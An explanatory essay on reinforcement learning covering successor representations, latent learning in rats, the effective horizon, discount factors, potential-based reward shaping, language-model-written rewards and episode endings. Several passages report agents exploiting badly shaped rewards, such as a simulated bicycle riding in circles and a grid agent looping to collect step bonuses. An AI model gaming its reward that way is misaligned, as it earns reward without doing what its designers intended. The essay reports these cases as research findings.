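Because the value is a product, we can't split the 0.275 in state 1 into a share for the reward and a share for the corridor, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Removing the reward makes the value zero, and so does walling it off.

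One complication is that M depends on the policy as well as on the transitions. In the plain corridor, an agent that always goes right has the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. So as soon as the agent learns from the reward and changes its behaviour, the reward affects M too. Stoewer and colleagues' simulations illustrate this. In an open room without rewards, the states that their network predicted from a given position lay around that position and away from the walls. In a maze with rewards, where a network had learned to choose its moves, the predictions leaned towards the rewards and largely left out the side arms. (The room and the maze also had different layouts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.)

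Under the best policy, a state's value depends on its distance from the goal. If moves always have the same result and the goal is d moves away, the value is γ^(d−1). *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a reward of −1 for every move instead of discounting, so the best attainable value, with its sign reversed, is the smallest expected number of moves to the goal. The paper shows that this number is never negative, is zero only at the goal, and is never larger than the total for going through some third state. A distance with these properties, which can differ between the two directions, is called a *quasi-metric*. Values under the random policy are a rougher guide to distance because they measure how soon an agent moving at random is likely to arrive. A state close to the goal can therefore have a low value if most wrong moves there end in a pit.

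### Rats that knew the maze before the food

Since M does not contain r, an agent could in principle learn the layout first and find out about the reward later. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the classic evidence for this in 1930. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, describes how they put three groups of hungry rats in a T-maze. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily got faster. Another never found any and improved little. The third found none until the eleventh day, but then soon caught up with the group that had always found food, and even ran faster. These rats had been learning about the maze for ten days without showing it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

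Catching up can be so quick because the values are the product of M and r. Suppose an agent has wandered through the five-state corridor for a long time without a reward and has learned M. When it first receives the reward at the right-hand end, it needs to change only one entry of r, and multiplying by M then gives it a value for every state. A Q-learning agent whose estimates are all zero changes only the estimate for going right in state 4 after its first success. It has to pass through the corridor again before any estimate for state 3 changes.

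*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reports simulations of this kind of learning in a 14-unit maze like Tolman's and in an open grid of 100 cells. The agents used neural networks to estimate a version of M. Some agents explored for 50 trials without a reward and then had 50 trials with one. They learned the route faster than agents that received the reward from the start.

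The way the agents had explored also affected how fast they later learned. They learned faster if their unrewarded trials had ended whenever they reached the future reward site than if they had wandered for a fixed time from various starting points. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment by Karn and Munn that found the same order in rats, and the wandering rats did better than rats with no chance to explore. M explains why ending trials at the food box helps, since it records where a particular way of behaving tends to lead, and those trials lead to the food box more often. In the simulation, though, part of the advantage may come from replay. To imitate the time that rats spent shut in the goal box, Menezes and colleagues had the agents whose trials ended at the goal replay a transition from the goal to itself, which the wandering agents did not do.

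The latent learning experiment shows that rats could learn most of what they needed for the route before the food was introduced. It does not show that a layout alone teaches an animal where to go. Being taken out at the food box may mark that spot as important even when it is empty, and *Tell me why* notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward.

An agent with a stored M can respond at once when the reward moves, but M describes the old transitions, so the agent keeps choosing a passage after someone blocks it. Tolman and Honzik used another maze to test the ability to adapt to blocked passages. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes the maze, in which three alleys of different lengths led to the food and the experimenters could block passages. An agent that relied on M alone would pass the devaluation test described earlier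 but fail this one, at least until it had relearned the matrix.

### Acting greedily on random play

In the corridor, evaluating the random policy once is enough to find the best policy. Textbook methods repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy, because the values of a bad policy may be a poor guide to good behaviour. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked how often one evaluation of the random policy is enough in tasks that researchers actually use.

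To do this they needed the complete transition graph of each task, and for most benchmarks nobody knew the number of states. They wrote a program that tried every action in every reachable state and recorded the result. The resulting dataset, BRIDGE, has 155 tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid grid worlds. All are deterministic, with a fixed starting state. They have 3 to 18 actions, up to tens of millions of states, and episodes of 10 to 200 steps.

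Q for the random policy could be computed exactly from the full graph. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking an action with the highest value of this Q was optimal. Agents were then trained for up to 5 million steps per task with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that makes small changes to a neural-network policy.

| Greedy action on the random policy's Q | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
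|---|---|---|
| Optimal (104 tasks) | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal (51 tasks) | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the tasks with the property and 29 per cent of those without it. Predicting success from this property alone is right for 116 of the 155 tasks, or 75 per cent, whereas always predicting success is right for 61 per cent.

The random policy has no aim, but its Q is calculated from the reward, so whether acting greedily on that Q is optimal depends on the reward as well as the environment's transitions. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state and exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1. Acting greedily is optimal here, because only the correct first action has a Q above zero. Suppose a different first action now earns a reward of 3/4 and nothing else changes. With two actions and ten steps, the correct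 first action has a Q of 1/512, or about 0.002, and the other has a Q of 0.75, so the greedy agent takes the 0.75 and loses the chance of 1.

### The effective horizon

Even where the greedy rule is optimal, an agent in training does not have the full graph and must estimate Q from experience. Laidlaw and colleagues devised a simple algorithm that does only this, which they call GORP, for *greedy over random policy*. It has two settings, a depth of lookahead k and a number of repetitions m, and it fixes the agent's actions one time step at a time:

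1. For every possible sequence of k actions, play m episodes. In each of them, repeat the actions fixed so far, then play the sequence, then act at random until the episode ends.
2. For each sequence, average the reward collected from the current step onwards.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action.
4. Move on to the next time step and start again, until every step of the episode has an action.

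With k = 1, the agent acts greedily on an estimate of the random policy's Q-function. With a larger k, it tries every sequence of k actions and uses random play only to estimate the value of the state each sequence reaches. In a task with A actions and episodes of T steps, the algorithm takes T²·A^k·m steps in total.

The *effective horizon* combines the two settings. For each k, let m_k be the smallest number of repetitions with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Then

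H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and with the best settings the algorithm needs T²·A^H steps. If there are three actions, for example, and k = 1 works with 81 repetitions, then H = 1 + log₃ 81 = 5. The random episodes have cost as much as four more steps of exhaustive search.

For comparison, an algorithm that must cope with any deterministic task may have to try about half of all A^T action sequences. H is close to T when only one sequence earns a reward, but it can also be very small. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H hardly depends on T, even if the agent receives all the rewards at the end of the episode. Random play also reaches the end, so its average returns include these delayed rewards even though the agent plans only one step ahead.

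The first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway* have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. That gives a bound of roughly 180 million steps, compared with 10²⁵ for exhaustive search. PPO and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) both solved this task in under 1.5 million steps.

The size of m depends on how far apart the Q values are, which in turn depends on the layout of the environment. In both eleven-state corridors from the previous section, the values under random play rise toward the reward, so acting greedily on them is optimal. But with γ = 0.9, the Q value of going right at the start exceeds that of going left by about 0.0034 in the corridor where a left move takes the agent back one state, and by only 0.0004 in the one where it takes the agent back to the beginning. A layout that makes the first success rare also makes these differences small, so an agent that estimates Q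 from samples would need far more of them to detect which action is better.

For tasks whose only reward is for reaching a goal, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives an upper limit on the effective horizon of 1 + log_A(log(2T)/p), where p is a lower bound on the chance that the agent's initial policy reaches the goal after any given action. With two actions, halving p adds 1 to the limit. An agent whose initial policy is better than random play has a larger p, and so a shorter effective horizon, in the same environment with the same reward.

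### How well the measure predicts training

Over the tasks that PPO solved, the step counts derived from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO actually took. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74. The two algorithms' results correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. Bounds based on the covering length had correlations of only 0.35 for PPO and 0.27 for DQN, partly because they require the agent to try everything, whereas an agent can ignore most of the environment when values rise steadily toward the reward. The effective horizon's estimates of the step counts were still typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

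These correlations come from tasks that differ in many ways at once, so they are weaker evidence than an intervention would be. Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the rewards of the grid worlds while keeping the transitions the same, using shaped rewards in 77 variants. The change in the effective horizon correlated with the change in training time at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Both correlations are moderate at best, and for DQN a simpler measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, reached 0.70. But bounds that leave out the reward cannot predict any of these changes in training time.

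The figure of 104 tasks out of 155 also depends on the length of the episodes and how often the agent acts. To keep the graphs small enough to store, Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the episodes, and in most Atari games they let the agent act only twice a second. *Breakout*, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, appears in several lengths with the same rules. At 10 and 20 steps, acting greedily on the random policy's Q is optimal. At 30 steps the agent needs a lookahead of 4, at 70 steps it needs 40, and at 200 steps it needs 105. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to short, coarsely timed versions of these benchmarks, and it might well be lower for longer ones.

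Full-length games are too large for an exact calculation, but GORP can still run on them. In deterministic versions of seven Atari games lasting up to half an hour, with k = 1, it scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. This suggests that the slope from random play remains useful over long episodes, even where following it is no longer optimal.

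The effective horizon fails most clearly as a predictor in *Pong*. With the game limited to 30 steps, it implies about 5 billion steps of training. GORP needed over 80 million, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learned how to hit the ball and reused that skill in every rally, while GORP has to learn each time step separately. If so, the difference comes from the learning algorithms, since the game and its reward were the same for all three.

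### Random transitions, and later uses

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, which is no use if the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues therefore made the 155 tasks unpredictable in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), giving every step a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. The earlier test was stricter and required the exact optimum.

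They also replaced GORP with SQIRL, which explores at random in the same way but trains a neural network to predict the return from each state and action. Experience in one state can therefore inform its choices in similar ones. Each algorithm had 5 million steps per task. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. The gap between GORP and SQIRL shows how much a learner gains from generalising when transitions are random. The experimenters tuned SQIRL more, searching for the best k and m in every task. They present it as a tool for understanding the other algorithms and don't claim it is practical.

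*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models, treating a written solution to a mathematics problem as a path through a tree. Each action adds a piece of text, paths never rejoin once they split, and the only reward is 1 at the end for a correct answer. The paper proves that always choosing the action with the highest Q under the random policy is optimal in such a tree. Here Q is the probability that continuing at random after an action leads to a correct answer. If Q is above zero, a correct answer is still reachable, so an agent that always picks the highest Q never enters a branch without one. The tree cannot contain a trap like the reward of 3/4, because every correct answer earns the same reward.

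The theorem assumes that the agent knows Q exactly, but for a long text, the chance that random pieces form a correct solution is too small to measure by sampling. The practical method of He and colleagues therefore starts from a trained language model and derives Q from the model's parameters. It also chooses at random among promising continuations to keep the solutions varied. On competition problems, it raised the share of correct first attempts by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because much of the guidance comes from what the model had already learned.

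The effective horizon is still awkward to use. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) found it hard to compute exactly even for small random trees with at most 122 states. The paper approximated it by simulation instead and left out the trees with random transitions. In a new environment, it is usually easier to train an agent than to calculate how long training should take.

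### The discount factor and the spread of rewards

The discount factor appears inside M, so it also affects the slope. In the plain five-state corridor, γ = 0.5 gives the values 0.013, 0.039, 0.144 and 0.536. These still increase toward the goal, but those at the far end are hard for an agent to distinguish from zero. With γ = 1 all four values are 1, because a random walk is certain to reach the goal eventually and the reward is no longer discounted for delay. Restoring the slope requires some discounting or a time limit such as the one in BRIDGE.

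With more than one reward, the discount factor γ can change which direction has the higher value. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives the example of a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. With a smaller γ, the 50 is discounted too heavily for the right branch to be worth more than 10, and with a larger γ, the later loss cancels most of the gain.

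They then tested how the best γ depends on where the rewards are. An agent in a grid world had to collect 40 rewards, arranged in two clusters of 20, and the experimenters varied the spread of each cluster from a standard deviation of 1 cell to 10. The agents used a method similar to Q-learning with a table of values, and the experimenters scored them on the total reward they collected and on the reward per step. For spreads of 1 to 5, the best discount factor was 0.938. For spreads of 6 to 10, it was 0.969. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many steps ahead a reward still counts, doubles from 16 to 32. (Samiei and colleagues call this quantity the effective horizon too, but it is unrelated to the measure defined above.)

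A larger discount factor makes sense when rewards are more scattered, because the agent has to walk further to the next one and needs a slope that reaches it. The experimenters tried only ten discount factors, and 0.938 and 0.969 are neighbours on that list, so the best value may rise gradually with the spread instead of jumping at 6. Larger discount factors also did better when each cluster had fewer rewards, down to 2, especially when the clusters were wide.

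These comparisons changed only the placement of the rewards, not the grid or its transitions. The learner's best setting therefore depends on the reward as well as the layout, and a designer who moves the rewards may have to retune the agent. Samiei and colleagues tried to avoid retuning with an agent that learns several value functions, each with its own discount factor, and also learns how to weight them. In a task with four rooms and a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the agent collected the large reward in all ten runs. But in five of those runs it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone, and it was less consistent at collecting the small rewards left in the rooms.

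## Shaped rewards and the knowledge of the environment they carry

An agent can follow the slope of its value function only after learning it, and before the first success there is none. A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can supply a slope in advance by adding terms to the reward, which is called reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simpler steps. The added terms speed up training if they match the environment, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and then the agent learns something the designer did not want.

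### Paying for progress

In the five-state corridor of the previous section, the only reward is 1 for entering state 5, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right and doesn't change the reward for steps to the left. An agent in state 4 receives 1.3 if it steps into state 5. If it steps back to state 3 and then moves between states 3 and 4 forever, it receives 0.3 on every second move. Its discounted return is then 0.27/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42, so the best policy never enters state 5.

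Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in seminar slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

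The learning algorithm worked properly in both cases, since it found the behaviour that earned the most reward. The environment also contributed to the failure, because the agent could go back and earn the same bonus again. If the corridor allowed only steps to the right, the bonus would do no harm.

### Why a potential cannot create a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are safe in any environment. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the term

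F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Apart from the discount, the agent gains what the potential rises by and pays what it falls by. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount:

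V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the actions keep their ranking by value and the best policy stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen notes. In a task that never ends, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume something further about the environment. Such an assumption holds in the corridor without left moves.

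The requirement that the potential be 0 in the final state is easy to overlook, but breaking it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer of the ten-cell maze adds 0.2 to every reward. The agent then does best to stay away from the goal, B1, because wandering for ever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while the five-step route to B1 is worth about 1.48. A constant potential of −2 gives the same bonus, F = −1.8 + 2 = 0.2, on every move but the last. Entering B1 ends the episode, so the potential there must be 0 and the last move should bring a bonus of 2. With this correction, wandering is still worth 2, but the route is worth about 2.66.

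Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an earlier proposal to shift all rewards by a constant misses this condition. They add that the potential must also be zero in the last state of an episode cut off at a time limit. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that depends on where it was when time ran out.

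### A wall in the way

The proof holds for every potential, including foolish ones, so it gives no help in choosing a good one. In this grid, the agent starts at S (cell C1), the goal is G (cell C7), and # marks a wall:

```
     1   2   3   4   5   6   7
A    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
B    .   .   #   #   #   .   .
C    S   .   .   .   #   .   G
D    .   .   #   #   #   .   .
E    .   .   .   .   .   .   .
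```

The wall is a U on its side, with cells C3 and C4 as the pocket. Every move gives a reward of −1 and rewards are not discounted, so the best policy takes the shortest route. That route is ten moves long and goes around the wall by row A or row E.

One possible potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, counted in steps as if the wall were not there. It rises from −6 at C1 to −3 at C4. Another is the negative of the length of the shortest open path, which is −10 at C1 and −11 at C4. Both potentials are zero at the goal. The table gives the reward for several moves, including the penalty of 1.

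| Move | Straight-line potential | Path-length potential |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to C2 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 to C3, into the pocket | 0 | −2 |
| C3 to C4 | 0 | −2 |
| C4 east, against the wall | −1 | −1 |
| C4 back to C3 | −2 | 0 |
| C2 to B2, the way round | −2 | 0 |

An agent that picks each move only by its next reward walks into C4 under the straight-line potential. It stays there pushing at the wall, because a push gives a reward of −1 and a step back gives −2. Under the path-length potential, the same agent walks the shortest route to the goal.

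A reinforcement-learning agent also takes later rewards into account, so it can learn to leave the pocket. Under either potential, the shortest route still beats a detour to C4 and back by 4, as it did before shaping. But with the straight-line potential, the early rewards draw the agent into the pocket, and it has to learn from experience that nothing good follows.

With the wall at C5 removed, the shortest route takes six moves and runs straight through the old pocket. The straight-line potential is now exact along this route, while the old path-length potential penalises the agent for the steps from C2 to C4. Both formulas are the same as before, so the difference comes from the transition graph. A good potential is the designer's summary of how far each state in that graph is from the goal.

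The path-length potential worked well because it equals the optimal value function V* in the original grid. Setting Φ = V* is the limiting case in any environment. The best action in each state then has an expected shaped reward of 0, every worse action has a negative one, and the optimal values of the shaped task are 0 everywhere. The agent needs to consider only its immediate reward, which avoids the kind of delay that slowed learning in the laser task, even when it lasted only a few steps. However, computing V* already amounts to solving the task.

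Designers usually settle for an approximation. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues tried in an open grid, where an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the number of rows and columns to the goal, divided by 0.8. The distance came from the map and the 0.8 from the transition probabilities. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rose with each flag, so the designers had to know which flags counted as progress. Ng and colleagues report that both kinds of potential substantially reduced learning time. As far as Klassen's description shows, neither grid had a pocket that could mislead a distance measure.

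### The same knowledge in the agent's memory

A designer can give an agent the same information without changing the reward at all. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential to the reward has the same effect as adding it to the agent's initial Q-values. The argument takes two lines. When a Q-learning agent with shaped rewards moves from s to s′, it corrects its estimate Q(s, a) in proportion to

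r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

An agent with the plain reward would make this same correction if its estimates were Q + Φ. So if the plain agent's estimates start higher than the shaped agent's by Φ, and both agents have the same experience, the difference remains Φ throughout training. Because Φ is the same for every action in a given state, both agents rank the actions identically and, under the ε-greedy rule, choose each action with the same probability.

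This complicates the question of whether the reward or the learner explains a behaviour. Suppose one agent quickly finds its way round the U-shaped wall because its reward includes a path-length potential, and another does so because its initial estimates contain the same numbers. If we tested the agents by intervention, we would attribute the first success to the reward and the second to the learner, although the designer gave both agents the same facts about where the walls are. The designer could also build those facts into the environment, for instance by starting early episodes close to the goal.

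The agent's initial estimates can also prevent a perfect potential from working well. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid of 25 by 25 cells with Φ = V*, keeping the reward the same and changing only the initial value of all the Q-values. When the Q-values started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took many more steps to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

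Their explanation is that the agent's early behaviour depends on how its first experiences compare with its expectations. If its initial estimates are too high, the agent tries every action, perhaps several times, before it settles on one. If they are too low, even a poor action turns out better than expected, so the agent keeps repeating whichever action it happened to try early on. Initial estimates slightly below zero work best with this potential, because only the best actions then turn out better than expected.

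When γ is below 1 and Φ is positive, discounting can also make the shaping term negative for a step to a better state. With γ = 0.9, a rise in potential from 5 to 5.5 gives a shaping term of 0.9 × 5.5 − 5 = −0.05. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adjusts the shaping terms to the initial estimates and the original reward. However, moves into terminal states may then bring a bonus or penalty of the wrong size. The best policy does not change, but the agent may spend much of its early training ending episodes or avoiding their end.

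### The best reward for a limited agent

Potential-based shaping protects the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, instead separate the objective from the reward and search for whatever reward serves the objective best. They call the objective *fitness*, by analogy with evolution, and compute it from the history h of an agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

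r* = arg max over r of E[fitness(h)],

where the average covers a range of environments and h is the history that a particular agent produces when it learns from the reward r. The reward that simply pays out fitness is one of the candidates, so r* can never do worse than that. It can do better because a real agent has a finite life and an imperfect learning method, and some other reward may teach it faster.

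Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 6 by 6 cells with partial walls and two boxes in corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, it must eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. The agent uses tabular Q-learning, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats. The boxes stay in the same corners during an agent's life, but the corners vary between environments. They evaluated 54,000 reward functions, each depending only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes.

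In one condition, an agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. The best reward function gave 0.7 for having eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box opened, before it had eaten. In the other condition, an agent lived for 20,000 steps and food appeared only in the second half. The best function again favoured opening boxes, since a hungry agent lost 0.01 when one had just opened and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they already knew how to get food when it appeared.

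Agents given the best reward ate from both boxes in turn, and they ate more meals over their lives than agents given the best reward based on meals alone, which mostly stayed near one box until it closed. Moving between the boxes yields more meals because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that moving would be better. If the boxes closed faster, waiting could be better.

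The extra reward for opening boxes creates a loop like the one that sent the bicycle round in circles. In this environment the loop is useful, because an agent cannot eat without opening a box. But some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and those agents ate less because they did not stop for the food.

The knowledge in this reward came from the search, which ran simulated lives in environments of the same kind as the test. Singh and colleagues think the reward captures what all the environments share, which is that food is in boxes and boxes have to be opened. The position of the boxes differs from life to life, so the agent has to learn it and store it in its value function. The best reward also depended on the agent. A small penalty for being hungry helped, partly because it made the initial Q-values near zero optimistic, which led the agent to explore.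 An agent that explored in some other way might not need the penalty.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, state that the designer of an agent with limited abilities can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. An exhaustive search over simulated lives usually takes too much computation, so their method adjusts the reward during the agent's life.

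### Potentials that nobody writes by hand

The ideal potential, V*, is unknown, but an agent could use its current estimate of V* instead. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential of a state to η times the agent's highest Q-value there, so the potential changes as the agent learns. The number η controls the strength of the shaping. In tests on 40 Atari games, with 10 million training steps and five runs per setting, an η of about 2 gave the best results overall, and agents learned faster with it than without shaping.

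Their proof that learning converges does not cover that setting, because it requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. For the game-by-game comparison, they also picked the best non-zero strength for each game from the same runs, which favours the method.

Such a potential contains only what the agent has learned from its own experience, so it can help the agent make more use of rewards it has already found, but it cannot help it find the first one. If the Q-values are stored in a table and start at zero, the potential and every shaping term stay at zero until the agent receives a reward. A neural network starts with uneven estimates, but those contain no information about the task either.

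*SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar potential for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. When rewards are sparse, an accurate model of the reward predicts zero almost everywhere, so most plans look equally good. SLOPE trains the reward model on shaped rewards instead. The potential comes from a slowly updated copy of the agent's value network. A lopsided training rule makes the network's estimates optimistic, so that a few successes are not lost among many failures. Because the potential keeps changing, the guarantee about the best policy applies to each version only while it is held fixed. Li and colleagues report better results than leading methods on more than 30 tasks. The agents also learn from demonstrations, which are records of somebody reaching the goal, so part of the knowledge of the environment here comes from outside.

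Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, obtain a potential from a model trained on images and text. They give the model a short description of the goal and two pictures of a simulated robot arm, and ask which picture is closer to the goal. A second network learns from many such answers to score single pictures. Its score, scaled to stay below the reward for success, is the potential.

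The models' answers were poor. On pictures from seven tasks, they matched the true order 48 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 49.5 per cent for always choosing the same position. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time, regardless of which picture came second. Agents with the potential still learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward in all five tasks where the answers were better than chance, and slightly faster in the two where they were not.

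Another method used answers of this kind directly as an extra reward, without the potential form. It helped in two of the five tasks but hindered learning in the other three. This is good evidence for the potential form, although the size of the effect is uncertain with five runs per task.

A further test makes it less clear how much the model's knowledge contributed. Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a chosen percentage of the time, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, but they still learned the task when every answer was wrong. After a slow start, those agents overtook agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may have made exploration more efficient even though its potential pointed away from the goal. Some of the benefit from the real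 model's answers could have the same cause.

Such a model can contribute information about what a finished task looks like, drawn from its training on other images. This is closer to straight-line distance than to path length. Two pictures may look almost the same even though the arm needs many moves to get from one to the other, and the model has no data from moving the arm with which to estimate how many.

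### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the shaping terms as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a description of each task and trained PPO agents on the rewards it wrote. In a revised method, they first trained an agent briefly on the reward, gave the model the results with a diagnosis, and asked for a better reward, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training in four grid-world tasks, averaged over ten runs.

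| Task | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

First attempts at DoorKey averaged 58.3 per cent, but the results were very uneven, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. In one failure, the agent learned to walk in circles, as in the bicycle example, because the model had added 0.02 for every step forward, so that fifty steps earned as much as a reward of 1. The agent reached the goal in about 5 per cent of episodes. In other failures, the model misread the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for the actions. These rewards did not have to be potential-based, so they were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

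In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and walk to the goal, in that order. The order is in the task description and holds wherever the key and the door are, so it can be built into a reward. FourRooms has no such intermediate steps, and the agent needs a route through the rooms, which the description does not contain. This may be why every kind of shaping did worse than no shaping in FourRooms, including the rewards written by people.

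Wang and colleagues also checked where the improvement after revision came from, since the revision prompts contained both a diagnosis of the model's own attempt and a list of common mistakes in reward design. When the model was given only the success rate and the average reward, the agents reached 68.6 per cent in DoorKey and 11.5 per cent in KeyCorridor. When it was also given the list, but not the diagnosis, they reached 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The remaining gap to the full method could be due to chance.

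In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same list and a complete description of the interface for their first attempt. Across two tasks, none of the six comparisons showed a gain from revision that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Much of the useful knowledge seems to have come from the researchers, who had written down how the interface worked and how rewards tend to go wrong.

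## Changing starts, resets and episode endings while the reward stays fixed

A designer who knows the layout of a task can also keep the reward fixed and change the environment. It is easy to change where episodes start, what returns the agent to a start, and what ends an episode. Each of these can determine whether an agent learns a task at all, though papers often mention them only as settings. The ending of an episode can also act as a reward.

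### What a constant reward teaches

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step until it falls over, which ends the episode. If the episode lasts T steps, the return is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

If an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls, its discounted return with γ = 0.99 is about 63 for 100 steps and almost 100 for 1,000 steps. The agent therefore does best to stay upright for as long as it can, although the reward is the same in every state. With a reward of −1 per step, it does best to fall at once, because its return is about −63 for 100 steps and −1 for a single step.

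If an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and falling ends the episode, it learns to stay standing because a fall cuts off its future reward. If the episode continues after a fall, the agent still receives 1 per step while lying on the ground. With a discount factor of 0.99, every policy then has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent has no reason to stand. The reward and the learner are unchanged, so the preference for standing comes from the ending. With the ending in place, a negative reward per step would lead the agent to seek the ending instead of avoiding it.

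This happens because ending an episode is equivalent to entering an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. The agent benefits from ending the episode only if it would otherwise receive less than 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment, death is the worst possible outcome if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward would leave the best policy unchanged.

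The rule for ending an episode also affects which states the agent learns about. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends an episode when the character's torso touches the ground. Without this rule, most of the early training data would show the character struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model states from which the character cannot recover.

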